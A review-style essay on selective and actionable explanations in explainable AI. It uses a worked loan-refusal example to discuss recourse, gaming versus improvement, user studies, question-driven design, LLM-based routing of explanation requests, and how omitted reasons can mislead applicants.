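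A responsive feature can still mislead someone who doesn't know how far to change it, or in which direction. Cheon and colleagues found a person who was using 99% of her available credit. A more complex model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have been approved only by earning at least 581 *less*. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists for this model contained even one feature that worked by itself, kept working beyond some threshold, and had to move in the expected direction. A list of feature names is therefore a poor format for recourse, because people need to know at least which way to change a feature and what value to aim for.

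The score also treats every reachable value as equally likely, whereas a real applicant would probably start with small changes. Cheon and colleagues offer a version that adds up the costs of the changes that work and favours features with low totals. But a total can be low because each working change has a low cost or because very few changes work, so an average cost would be easier to interpret.

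### Gaming and improvement

A change can pass all these tests without making the applicant a better borrower. If she updates her browser and reduces her debt ratio to 31%, her score falls to 1.45 − 0.50 − 0.98 = −0.03, and the lender approves the loan. If she kept the old browser, her score would be 0.47, and she would also have to wait for four of her five enquiries to expire to get approval. Updating the browser is much easier than waiting, so a method using almost any realistic cost function would recommend it, even though it does not make her more likely to repay.

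*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses causation to distinguish improvement from gaming. A person's response to a model is improvement if it causes a positive change in the outcome the model predicts, which here is repayment, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) illustrates this with a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Coughing is a symptom, so a visitor can get a better prediction by taking cough drops, but this does not make anyone safer. Getting vaccinated reduces the actual risk. Karimi and colleagues' causal method would not rule out the cough drops, because it models how features affect each other but is designed only to change the prediction.

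König and colleagues replace the aim:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(good outcome | do(a), x) ≥ γ

The expression do(a) means the person carries out the action, and γ is her desired probability of success. For the loan, the good outcome is repaying it. Updating the browser would fail this test, while paying off debt would probably pass because it leaves more money for the new loan.

Credit enquiries are harder to classify. If people make many enquiries because they are short of money, the enquiries are a symptom. Someone who stops applying for credit but is still short of money looks safer to the model, although their risk hasn't fallen. Lai and colleagues give enquiries as an example of a helpful, changeable reason, but acting on it may therefore be a way of gaming the model.

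Some changes that would get a person approved by a model are harmful advice. One option that Ustun and colleagues' method listed for a 28-year-old was to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The method had worked correctly, since this change would have led to approval, but the model had learned a mistaken pattern.

It is less clear that a lender should hide ways of gaming its model from applicants. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model does something morally questionable. If a lender marked an applicant down for their browser but left this out of the explanation, it would protect itself from gaming, but the applicant would not learn that the decision rested partly on an irrelevant reason.

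Here it is better to remove the browser from the model, but removing a feature can sometimes make predictions worse. Symptoms are good evidence of infection, so a hospital that ignored them would predict infection less accurately. König and colleagues therefore keep the symptoms in the model and change the recommendation. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) instead proposes designing the model and the recommendations together, and reports that this reduces the incentive to game the model and makes predictions more accurate.

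### The gap between features and actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, raise several objections to advice that consists of new feature values. One is that a feature does not always correspond to a single action. An applicant who needs a higher income could change jobs, wait for a raise or work longer hours. If the model also uses length of employment, changing jobs could lead to another refusal, because it resets that feature to zero. Waiting for a raise would increase both features, so a smaller raise might be enough.

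The loan applicant faces similar complications. Suppose she lowers her debt payments by refinancing, which requires a new credit application. She would have one enquiry instead of zero, and with a debt ratio of 34% her score would be 0.08, so she would be refused again. But if she has to wait a year for her old enquiries to expire, her credit history grows to five years, and with no enquiries a debt ratio of 36% would be enough.

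Causal recourse is a good reply in principle because it calculates such side effects. But Karimi and colleagues assume that each action directly changes only one feature, and they leave actions that change several at once, such as finding a better-paid job, to later work. Somebody also has to list the actions people might take, and a lender may not think of refinancing.

People may also change features that the explanation left out. An applicant who knows only that she should raise her income and cut her debt might change jobs without realising that her length of employment matters. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of features that should not change to the explanation, or recommending a slightly larger change than necessary as a buffer. A buffer would help the loan applicant, because a single new enquiry would add 0.15 to her score and undo either of the plans that bring it just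 below zero.

#### Costs and privacy

Barocas and colleagues also object to using the training data to estimate how hard a change is. In one lender's data, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's, to $10,000. Neither figure has much to do with how hard these changes are for a particular applicant. To estimate that difficulty, a lender might have to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices.

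Asking people to compare plans is a fairly good reply. The applicant can reject a plan that involves longer hours without mentioning that she looks after a sick parent. If the lender offers a varied set of plans, she reveals even less. But the lender still writes the plans and has no duty to act in her interest. Barocas and colleagues point out that loans come at different interest rates, so a lender could direct applicants towards the rate that earns it the most. Learning applicants' preferences would not prevent this, and could even help the lender do it.

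#### Models that change

Recourse takes time, and the lender may have updated its model by the time an applicant reapplies. Barocas and colleagues mention recessions and changes in borrowers' behaviour as reasons for an update. Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model has changed.

Whether such a promise is reasonable depends partly on whether the change is gaming or improvement. König and colleagues argue that a lender commits itself to wrong decisions by promising to reward a change that brings no improvement. If the change makes the applicant a better borrower, any accurate model should reward it anyway.

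When many people follow advice, they can even cause a model update that makes the advice useless. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches useful skills, so it should still predict ability even if many rejected applicants get one. But software can generate GitHub activity automatically. If many applicants use such software, GitHub activity will stop predicting ability, and the next version of the model may give it no weight.

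The same could happen with the browser. Suppose so many applicants update their browsers that the lender's next model gives the feature no weight, while everything else stays the same. The applicant with a debt ratio of 31% and a new browser would then score 0.02, and the lender would refuse her again. If she had instead reduced her debt ratio to 34% and her enquiries to zero, she would score −0.52.

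The 2025 paper proves that recourse can invalidate itself when it relies on effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, instead of its causes. In its experiments, both standard counterfactuals and causal recourse often became invalid, while improvement-focused recourse remained valid in a wide range of settings. The analysis assumes a fixed acceptance threshold, so it doesn't cover a lender that becomes stricter in a recession. A time-limited promise to approve applicants who make the recommended changes would protect them, and the lender would not have to make bad loans if it recommended only changes that bring real improvement.

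### How people respond to actionable explanations

In their survey, Ahn and colleagues found that people favoured counterfactuals for a refused loan but not for every kind of decision. Smaller studies have since examined when people want counterfactuals.

*From Facts to Foils* reports a study of 17 people recruited through personal contacts. Participants looked at six illustrated scenes in which a smart home or office did something confusing, such as locking a meeting room. For each scene, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. In a scene with dimmed lights, the causal explanation was that only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that the lights would be at full brightness if someone had connected a device to the projector.

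Neither type of explanation did better overall. Participants tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation offered a way to do so. They found the causal explanations much clearer (an average rating of 4.24, compared with 2.94) but rated the content of the counterfactuals as slightly more useful (3.65, compared with 3.53). With so few participants, the small difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. The difference in clarity is large enough to take seriously, though it might shrink with better wording of counterfactuals such as "The blinds would be rolled down completely if the plant lights were not off."

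It can also help to know which changes would have made no difference. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) study "even if" explanations, such as "Even if you asked for a $10k loan, you would still be refused." Their method adds a feature that helps explain why the outcome stays the same. The explanation for the loan applicant might be "Even if you had made no credit enquiries, the lender would have refused you, because your debt is high."

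They tested this on 15 people, each of whom read 32 loan scenarios and chose the explanation that would be more useful to the customer. Participants chose the version with the added reason 80% of the time for refused loans and 69% of the time for approved loans. In a second study, another 15 people compared "even if" explanations without added reasons. For refused loans, they chose explanations the method scored as good over those it scored as bad 81% of the time.

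Both results were statistically significant, but they came from very few people, each of whom made many choices. The first result is also unsurprising, since the preferred version contained everything in the other version and more. Neither study compared "even if" explanations with counterfactuals or tested what people would do after reading them. Still, "even if" explanations address a weakness of counterfactuals, which don't show when a change that seems promising would achieve nothing.

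Other research supports learning from each person how much different changes matter to them. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 43 people took part in two interview sessions. In the first, they compared pairs of counterfactuals, and the researchers used these comparisons to estimate how much each person cared about each feature. These personal weights predicted which counterfactuals people preferred with 84.37% accuracy. They matched people's preferences 34% better than measures such as the size of the change, so people evidently do not regard the smallest change as the best one.

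*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews several earlier user studies. People generally found counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, especially after an unfavourable decision, but a counterfactual that ignored their needs could be worse than a list. They also preferred personal plans to generic ones.

One of the reviewed studies found that participants benefited more from setting limits on what could change than from ranking features by priority. Lai and colleagues propose asking applicants which features they could change or could change with less effort, which combines limits with ranking. If the loan applicant ranked debt as her easiest feature to change, a system might recommend cutting her ratio to 24%. If she could also specify that 30% was the lowest she could reach, its recommendation would also have to include reducing her enquiries.

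## Which users and questions call for which goal

A refused applicant wants to know what to change, but other people may read an explanation of the same refusal for different reasons. Lai and colleagues list six common uses of AI explanations and suggest a selectivity goal for each. They also suggest a question designers could ask users to find out which features to select. They offer all of this as examples, not best practice.

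| User | Use | Goal | Intended benefit | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Judging whether a review is positive | Relevance | Easier to use | Which words are relevant to the review's sentiment? |
| Loan officer | Assessing an applicant's risk | Relevance | Easier to use | How do the features rank by importance for this applicant's risk? |
| Auditor | Checking predictions of reoffending for bias | Relevance | Easier to use | Which features are relevant to making unfair predictions? |
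| Machine learning engineer | Debugging a model | Abnormality | Finding errors accurately and efficiently | Which features should the model not base its decisions on? |
| Sales analyst | Discovering new knowledge | Abnormality | Finding unknown patterns efficiently | Which features are less familiar to you as predictors of sales? |
| Loan applicant | Getting a better decision | Changeability | Making useful changes easier | Which features could you change, or change with less effort? |

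The question a user is asked matters more than the name of the goal. An auditor might answer "race" when asked what makes predictions unfair, and an engineer might give the same answer when asked what the model should not use. The system would then highlight the same feature for both, although the auditor's goal is relevance and the engineer's is abnormality. The analyst's goal is also abnormality, but she names features whose influence she is unsure about, while the engineer names features that she is sure should have no influence.

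A loan officer or an auditor could find an explanation easy to use and still reach the wrong conclusion, so "easier to use" is also a modest aim for them. Lai and colleagues tested only one of the six uses, the consumer's.

### One refusal, three selections

A lender's system could select explanations by relevance when a loan officer opens a refused application, by abnormality when an engineer opens it, and by changeability when the system writes to the applicant.

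| Feature | Contribution to refusal score | Loan officer sees | Engineer sees | Applicant sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.70 | Highlighted | – | Reduce from 45% to 34% |
| Income | +0.60 | Highlighted | – | – |
| Credit enquiries | +0.60 | Greyed out | – | Wait for all five to expire |
| Outdated browser | +0.45 | Greyed out | Highlighted | – |
| Years of credit history | +0.40 | Highlighted | – | – |
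| Late payments | −0.30 | Highlighted | – | – |

The officer's and the applicant's selections share only the debt ratio, and the engineer's has nothing in common with either. Each selection is still a reasonable answer to that person's question. The officer wants to know whether the applicant is a bad risk, the engineer whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, and the applicant how to get the loan.

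The table assumes that the lender leaves the browser out of its advice to the applicant, because updating it would be easy but would not make her more likely to repay.

### Why a job does not settle the goal

Lai and colleagues' list would fail as a rule that gives each job its own goal, because the same person can ask different questions. Suppose the loan officer knows the applicant's employer well and thinks the refusal is a mistake. She is now asking whether the model is wrong. The relevance display is little help because the four highlighted features, which produce a 60% chance of refusal by themselves, make the decision look justified.

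The engineer's selection would serve the officer better, because the browser is the clearest sign that the model has learned an unsound pattern. It would not change the decision for this applicant, whose score would still be 1.00 without the browser's contribution. But it would give the officer a good reason to report the model, which may have refused other people by a narrower margin.

If the applicant asks over the phone how to get approved next time, the officer needs the explanation selected by changeability. If the applicant decides to challenge the refusal instead of reapplying, her best argument is that the browser affected the decision, but an explanation selected by changeability leaves the browser out.

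Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, make the same point in general terms. They divide people into engineers, users and "affectees" (people affected by a system they do not operate). They define these groups by what people want, so anyone who wants to understand a system's inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job. Goals often go with jobs, so a person's job is a sensible first guide to their goal. But Zhou and Danks suspect that people switch rapidly between goals, as the officer does.

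They also match each group with a kind of understanding:

- Affectees need to know which differences in the input would have changed the output.
- Users need to know what the system is for and when it works well.
- Engineers need to know the processes inside it, including the algorithm and the training data.

Affectees need something close to changeability but broader. Someone misidentified by a face recognition system may want to know that a faulty camera was responsible, even if she can't fix it. The other two groups need information that a selection of features may not provide. A loan officer may learn more from a note that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants than from any list of reasons. An engineer who sees the browser highlighted knows where to start but still has to find out how the model came to use it.

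The purpose also affects how accurate an explanation has to be. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that a plausible explanation may be enough for someone who is merely puzzled by a service robot, while an investigator needs the true reason. By this standard, an officer who suspects a mistake needs the true reason for the refusal.

### The kinds of question people ask

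In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a "question bank" of typical questions about AI systems and discussed it with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. (Liao later co-wrote *Selective Explanations*.) Some of the question bank's nine categories concern the system as a whole, such as its training data or accuracy. Others concern a single prediction, and four of these lead to different ways of selecting features.

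| Kind of question | Example | What determines the features to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the model refuse her? | Relevance or abnormality, depending on the purpose |
| Why not | Why did it not accept her, when it accepted someone similar? | The differences between the two applicants |
| What if | What if she had made no credit enquiries? | The person asking, who names the feature |
| How to get another result | What would get her approved? | Changeability |

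A "what if" question can be answered by calculation alone, without a selectivity goal. For example, with no enquiries, the applicant's score would fall to 0.70, which is still a 67% chance of refusal.

"Why not" questions can produce a very different selection from "why" questions. Suppose the lender accepted someone with the same debt ratio, credit history and clean record, who earned $50,000, had made one enquiry and used a current browser. That person scored −0.25, which is 1.70 lower than the refused applicant. Income and enquiries account for 0.60 each, and the browser for the remaining 0.50. The debt ratio contributed most to the refusal, but it doesn't explain the difference because both applicants have the same one.

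"Why" questions are harder to interpret because people ask them for many reasons. A designer of a supply-chain tool told Liao and colleagues that managers want to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. Although these managers ask for a cause, selecting explanations by changeability would come closer to meeting their need.

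Counting people's questions is therefore a risky way to infer their needs. The designers ranked "why" questions near the top and could recall users asking only three questions about "what if" or how to get another result. But few products could answer such questions, and some people who asked "why" may have wanted to know what to do.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a guide for choosing techniques. It suggests methods such as LIME and SHAP for "why" questions and counterfactuals for questions about how to get a different result. They tried it with a team developing a system to predict problems such as unplanned hospital admissions. In one interview, a prospective user came up with 12 questions. She asked about a patient's main risk factors, then about changes she could make to the patient's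 care, and then about the people in the training data. No single selection could have answered all 12 questions, even though they came from one person in the same job.

The original question bank relied on designers' accounts of what users ask. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues compared it with what 12 art historians said while using an AI image-search tool (*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, 2023). They had to add 11 questions, including which museum a picture came from, whether the system learned from the user's searches, and who was responsible for it. Selecting among a model's features would not answer any of these.

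*Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) starts from purposes instead of questions. People may want to narrow down the causes of a result, learn how the system behaves in general, or predict and control what it does. For narrowing down causes, Lim and colleagues recommend showing the input values and answering "why" and "why not" questions. Similar cases and information about certainty help people learn, while "what if" and "how to" explanations help them predict and control.

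They knew of no explanation based on feature attributions that served prediction and control. This is a problem for Lai and colleagues' version of changeability, which selects from attributions and so does not tell an applicant what values to reach.

People may also ask different questions for the same purpose. In earlier research that Lim and colleagues describe, some people asked "what if" to find out how a phone app would behave in a new situation, while others tried out the situation and then asked "why".

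### What people preferred in written scenarios

The survey by Ahn and colleagues, in which 698 people each ranked explanations of one AI decision, tested whether preferences depend on the situation. It covered six types of explanation:

- a complete explanation, covering all the causes
- a counterfactual
- a contrast with somebody who had the opposite result
- a contrast with the person's own earlier situation
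- a brief comparison with people who had the same result
- a thorough comparison with people who had the same result

The complete explanation came first overall. Participants had more trouble picking out the important information in it than in most of the others, but they thought it helped them most to understand the decision.

The refused loan was the clearest exception, with people favouring the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant, but the ranking changed in other scenarios too. When an app predicted that a journey would take 20 minutes longer than usual, a contrast with the person's normal journeys did about as well as the complete explanation. After a worrying diagnosis, a contrast with somebody at lower risk also did about as well as the complete explanation.

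These results fit the idea that people want an answer to the question their situation raises, but they are weaker evidence for selecting explanations by changeability. In the paper's loan scenario, a 67-year-old retiree asks the bank's chatbot why it refused her a loan. According to the counterfactual, the applicant could have had the loan with a job and an income above a certain level, which a retiree could not easily arrange. Participants may have liked a clear statement of what made the difference, whether or not anyone could act on it.

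People in the same situation also wanted different explanations. Of the 77 participants who commented on comparisons, 14 disliked comparisons with other people, and they ranked the counterfactual highest on average. Another 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves and preferred the explanations based on similar cases.

Rankings of written scenarios can show which explanations appeal to people. The researchers assigned scenarios at random, so differences in rankings between scenarios probably reflect the situations rather than the readers. But rankings cannot show whether anyone understood the decision, would have acted on the explanation or would have noticed an error in it. No participant's own loan was at stake, and the researchers assumed all the explanations were accurate. The survey also does not show that people would want an explanation of every feature in a large model,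 which would be much harder to read than an explanation of every cause in a short story.

### When people cannot use the features they asked for

People sometimes ask for an explanation and then find they can't use it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about an AI tool being developed to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting syndrome, in lung cancer patients. Seven considered an explanation essential, and four thought it would be nice to have. When asked what it should contain, the clinicians most often named the features behind the decision.

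The researchers then showed them a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient, which listed the five features that had contributed most. These were measurements of organs and tissues from a scan, such as the pancreas and various muscles. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the features, although some knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the AI was right. Only two said they could, and both worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that deals with these scans.

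The doctors who treat the patients and would have to explain the alert to them could not use the explanation. Nuclear medicine specialists could check the alert and pass on their reasons, but one of them expected other doctors to read only the conclusion of a report.

This was a small study of a mock-up, and it recorded what clinicians thought they could do, not how well they judged real cases. But it suggests a limit to what any selectivity goal can achieve. The clinicians all had to decide whether to believe the alert, and their training determined whether they could use the explanation. Selecting for relevance would not have solved the problem, because the model used very few of the features an oncologist uses in her own work. The model's developers would have had to give it different features or translate the existing ones into terms she could check.

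### Letting a language model choose the explanation

If the right explanation depends on a person's question, somebody has to match the two. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users cannot reliably do this for themselves. They discuss the choice between techniques, such as image highlighting and counterfactuals, but their reasoning also applies to the choice between selectivity goals. It has seven premises:

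1. An AI model is a function that turns inputs into outputs.
2. An explanation technique takes an input and a model and returns an explanation.
3. Different techniques may answer different kinds of question.
4. A user's uncertainty at any given moment is specific. Only some techniques can therefore resolve it.
5. Users express their uncertainty in ordinary language, not by naming a technique.
6. Conventional interfaces require somebody to choose a technique. The user therefore has to translate a question into a choice.
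7. Designers cannot assume that users know which technique answers which question. Users' choices are therefore unreliable.

Vlases and Morrison write the user's uncertainty as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the case, y is the prediction and φ is the gap in the user's understanding, including the reason for wanting to fill it. If E*(ω) is the set of techniques that would help and ê is the chosen technique, the selection problem occurs when:

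ê ∉ E*(ω)

Probably only some explanation techniques will help a given user, and sometimes none will. The set E*(ω) was probably empty for the oncologists who saw the SHAP explanation, meaning that no existing technique would have helped them.

The claim that users must choose is less convincing. Many interfaces offer a single explanation that a developer chose in advance. Vlases and Morrison handle this by counting the developer as the user, but an applicant who receives a letter with four reasons has not chosen anything. The final premise also doesn't describe developers very well, because they usually know the techniques but don't know what the reader wants. Vlases and Morrison recognise this difference, which suggests a stronger version of their argument in which neither side has all the knowledge needed to choose well.

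Vlases and Morrison also have little evidence that users choose badly. They argue that the question bank exists because nobody can expect users to match questions to techniques. But Liao and colleagues created it to study and support designers' work, and it would be useful to designers even if users chose well. Vlases and Morrison also cite the finding of Sipos and colleagues that some of the bank's questions were hard to tell apart, but the researchers had this difficulty when using the questions to classify what the art historians had said. Even if we can't assume that users choose well, it doesn't follow that they choose badly. Vlases and Morrison call for studies of how well users choose.

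Many users would probably struggle to choose between techniques called "SHAP" and "counterfactual". Selectivity goals are easier to describe in plain language. A lender could offer buttons labelled "What counted most?", "What was unexpected?" and "What can I change?", and most applicants could probably find the one they wanted.

Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to pass each user's question to a suitable explanation technique. They outline a version for medical imaging in which Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses among four techniques, and users who know what they want can bypass the model. They have not yet tested the system with users.

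The main difficulty is that the router receives the question but not the purpose behind it. The officer, the engineer and the applicant could all type "Why did the model refuse this application?" A router that used only those words would give them all the same answer, and one that inferred the purpose from their roles would give the wrong kind of explanation to the officer who suspected an error. Vlases and Morrison accept that a question may not fully express someone's uncertainty, and suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal. In the loan example, it would be worth asking whenever the purpose was unclear. It would usually be enough to ask whether the person wants to check the decision, challenge it or get a different one.

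Similar systems suggest that the technical side is feasible. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a language model interprets the question and picks from a fixed set of operations, which ordinary software then carries out on the AI model and its data. This keeps the language model from making up the numbers. In the *SimXAI* (2026) user study, people reached correct answers faster with a new conversational system than with the older TalkToModel, and 80% preferred the new one.

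Making explanations easier to get does not always lead to better decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations in an experiment where 306 people decided on loan applications. It found that participants relied more on the AI, with clear patterns of over-reliance. So even if a router gives people the explanation they asked for, they may still be too willing to accept the model's mistakes.

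Vlases and Morrison suggest comparing their router with an interface that presents the same techniques without it. A good test would also assign each participant a purpose, such as finding a way to get a loan approved, finding grounds for challenging a refusal, or deciding whether the model was right. Participants would phrase their own questions, and researchers could count how many achieved their purpose with the router, with plainly labelled buttons, and with one fixed explanation for everyone.

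## When leaving reasons out misleads

Critics of selective explanations can put their objection as a short argument:

1. An explanation should report what drove the model's prediction.
2. A selective explanation leaves out some of what drove it.
3. A selective explanation therefore misinforms people.

The first premise is hard to dispute if it means that everything in an explanation should be true of the model. If it means that an explanation should contain every reason, almost no explanation satisfies it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* separates faithfulness from completeness, which is whether an explanation gives enough detail about the variables and values the model used, and points out that explanations of a model too complex to follow cannot always be both perfectly faithful and perfectly complete. Even the unselected explanations in the film-review experiments covered only ten words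 per review.

The second premise is true of almost any selection, but the conclusion does not follow from it. An explanation misleads people when it gives them false beliefs, and leaving out a reason does not do that by itself. The argument needs another premise, that people assume the missing reasons did not matter. Sometimes they are right to assume this. When Alice told Bob that Charlie was cross "because you were late", Bob could infer that the forgotten birthday was not a problem. If Charlie had also minded about the birthday, Alice's answer would have been true but would still have misled Bob.

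### A true letter that misleads

Suppose the lender from the earlier example refuses a second applicant, and its letter mentions only reasons she can change.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution to refusal score | In the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 1 | +0.64 | No |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 43% | +0.56 | Yes |
| Credit enquiries | 3 | +0.30 | Yes |
| Income | $50,000 | 0.00 | No |
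| Outdated browser | 0 | −0.05 | No |
| Late payments | 0 | −0.30 | No |
| Average applicant's score | | −1.00 | |
| **Applicant's total score** | | **0.15** | |

The letter gives sound advice. If she cut her debt ratio to 40%, her score would fall to −0.06 and the lender would approve the loan.

But suppose the letter begins, "We refused your application because of your debts and recent credit enquiries." She could reasonably conclude that the lender would refuse anyone with the same debts and enquiries. In fact, someone who differed from her only in having nine years of credit history would score −0.49 and get the loan. She would also have no reason to ask whether counting years of credit history is fair to young people.

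The lender could fix this without changing its advice by adding one sentence, such as "The largest factor was your short credit history, but you could still qualify by reducing your debts." The omission misleads her only if the lender presents the list as the reasons for its decision rather than as things she can do about it.

### What people read into an explanation

The missing premise is a claim about how people read explanations, and the research for *Explanation Navigator* provides some evidence for it. The researchers first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The participants looked at an AI's decision about an application for a higher credit card limit and saw three explanations of it, one at a time. One gave feature attributions, another was a counterfactual, and the third was a set of curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature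 varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, participants answered four questions:

- Which three features had the biggest impact?
- Did a particular feature help or hurt the applicant?
- Would a higher value of that feature raise the score?
- What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50?

No single explanation could answer all four, but participants seldom said an answer was missing. They usually inferred one from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine thought the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original decision. The second loan applicant would make the same mistake if she took the changeable reasons for the main ones.

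Attributions caused a different error. One participant saw that three features had counted against the applicant and concluded that their values were too low. For a feature such as debt, this reasoning would lead people to raise the value when they should lower it.

Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and to ignore the others or treat them as confirmation. A chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the first interpretation.

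The researchers then tested two improved chatbots in an online experiment with 316 people. Each participant saw either attributions or curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation and a brief note about what it showed. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and the chatbot told them when the explanation lacked the information they needed and why. The third group's chatbot, the full Explanation Navigator, did the same and then supplied an explanation that had that information.

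Afterwards, all participants answered ten questions without the chatbot about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

| Type of explanation | Explanation only | Chatbot that stated the limits | Chatbot that also supplied the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
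| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Among people who saw attributions, accuracy on the questions that the explanation *could* answer also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so those who used the full system had not simply learned to pick "cannot tell" every time. But both chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions during the practice stage and spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

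The evidence is indirect because the explanations in this study left out certain kinds of information, whereas a selective explanation leaves out certain features. It still supports the missing premise, because most people who had only an explanation did not notice its limits. It also suggests that the loan letter could help by stating that the changeable reasons are not a ranking and then giving the largest reason. This would be only a partial remedy, since even people who had used the full system missed more than a third of the gaps.

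### Hiding, greying out or highlighting

Lai and colleagues describe three ways to display selected reasons, which differ in how much a reader can still learn about the unselected ones.

| Display | What the reader can still see | Main risk | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the other reasons | Only the selected reasons | The reader assumes nothing else counted | Advice on what to do next, with the main reasons stated separately |
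| Grey out the other reasons | Which other reasons counted, and sometimes how much | The reader skips them | Deciding whether to accept a prediction |
| Highlight the selected reasons in the full list | Everything in the original explanation | The list is too long to read | Debugging, auditing or challenging a decision |

Greying out can preserve a lot of information or very little. In the film-review system, a greyed-out word lost its colour and shade, so readers could see only that it had affected the prediction. Explanations of tabular data usually use bar charts. A designer can grey out a bar without changing its length or direction, so a loan officer would lose almost nothing except emphasis.

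Highlighting reasons within the full list is the safest choice for someone who wants to challenge a refusal, because the strongest argument may concern a reason that the lender considers unimportant. But a full list is impractical in a letter about a model with hundreds of features. The lender could instead state the total contribution of the reasons it left out. It should give separate totals for and against the applicant, because a net figure can hide a large reason. The reasons missing from the second applicant's letter add up to only +0.29, which combines +0.64 from her short credit history with −0.35 from her clean payment record and up-to-date browser.

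### Measuring what a selection leaves out

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study explanations that hold with high probability, and use a measure that suits the problem of the loan letter. They call it relevance error:

relevance error = P(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z matches x on the stated features)

Here x is the person who received the explanation, z is a randomly drawn case, and f is the model. The quantity is the chance that someone who matches the stated reasons gets a different decision than x.

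They illustrate this with an approved loan applicant. A rule that guaranteed approval might have to fix six features, including how long the applicant had held an account and a job. A shorter explanation might mention only an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%. If 2% of the people who met these two conditions received a refusal, the relevance error would be 0.02. The applicant would have an explanation short enough to remember and a figure for how often it fails. (The 2% is part of the illustration, not a result from real lending data.)

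The second applicant's letter has a much higher relevance error. Suppose, for simplicity, that people with her debt ratio and number of enquiries match her in everything except credit history. The lender would refuse those with up to two years of history and approve those with three or more. If 85% of them have at least three years, the relevance error is 85%. Adding credit history to the letter would reduce the error to zero.

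The relevance error depends heavily on the comparison group. If the lender counted only people whose credit history was within a year of hers, it would refuse all of them, and the same letter's error would be zero. Koriche and colleagues let the user set how closely the comparison cases must resemble the original. A lender that reports a relevance error should also report whom it compared her with, since it could otherwise pick a group that makes its letter look accurate.

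Koriche and colleagues prove that an efficient exact method for finding the best short explanation of a neural network's decision is unlikely to exist. They instead minimise a related error that is easier to estimate from samples. In their tests, this produced explanations with a consistently lower relevance error than LIME's. Checking a letter that a lender has already written is simpler. The lender can generate many applicants who match the stated reasons, run the model on each, and count how many get a different decision.

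However, a selection of reasons can have a low relevance error and still mislead. The first applicant, whose browser was outdated, had a 45% debt ratio, a $38,000 income and four years of credit history. These three facts guarantee a refusal, because even with no late payments, no enquiries and a current browser, her score would be 0.20. A letter that gave only these reasons would have a relevance error of zero, although the browser added 0.45 to her score. Relevance error measures whether the stated reasons were enough for the decision, and they can be enough even when the model also used a reason it should not have.

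A list of important features also leaves out whether each one raised or lowered the result. In another example from Koriche and colleagues, a borrower pays 8% interest. If she were told only that debt and credit history were the important features, she would not know that her low debt took 3 percentage points off the rate while her short credit history added 11.

### Who does the selecting

The lender usually writes the letter, and some true reasons are more convenient for it than others. High debt and low income make a refusal look prudent, but an outdated browser makes the model look poorly designed, and a short credit history may prompt questions about age discrimination. The lender can leave out the browser and the credit history without writing anything false.

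Lakkaraju and Bastani's deliberately misleading explanations won experts' trust, but their study does not show how often companies mislead people or how well such deception works when every stated reason is real. The *Explanation Navigator* experiment suggests one reason a lender might prefer not to mention an explanation's limits. Participants who learned the limits of an attribution explanation, but did not get the missing information, gave it lower ratings for detail than participants who got only the explanation.

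Selecting for changeability can make a model look fairer than it is, even if nobody intends to deceive. Applicants cannot change their age or race, and young applicants cannot quickly acquire a long credit history. A system that keeps only changeable features would remove all of these from every letter. Someone who read the lender's letters to look for age bias would find only debts and enquiries. An auditor therefore needs the full attributions or a selection made for auditing.

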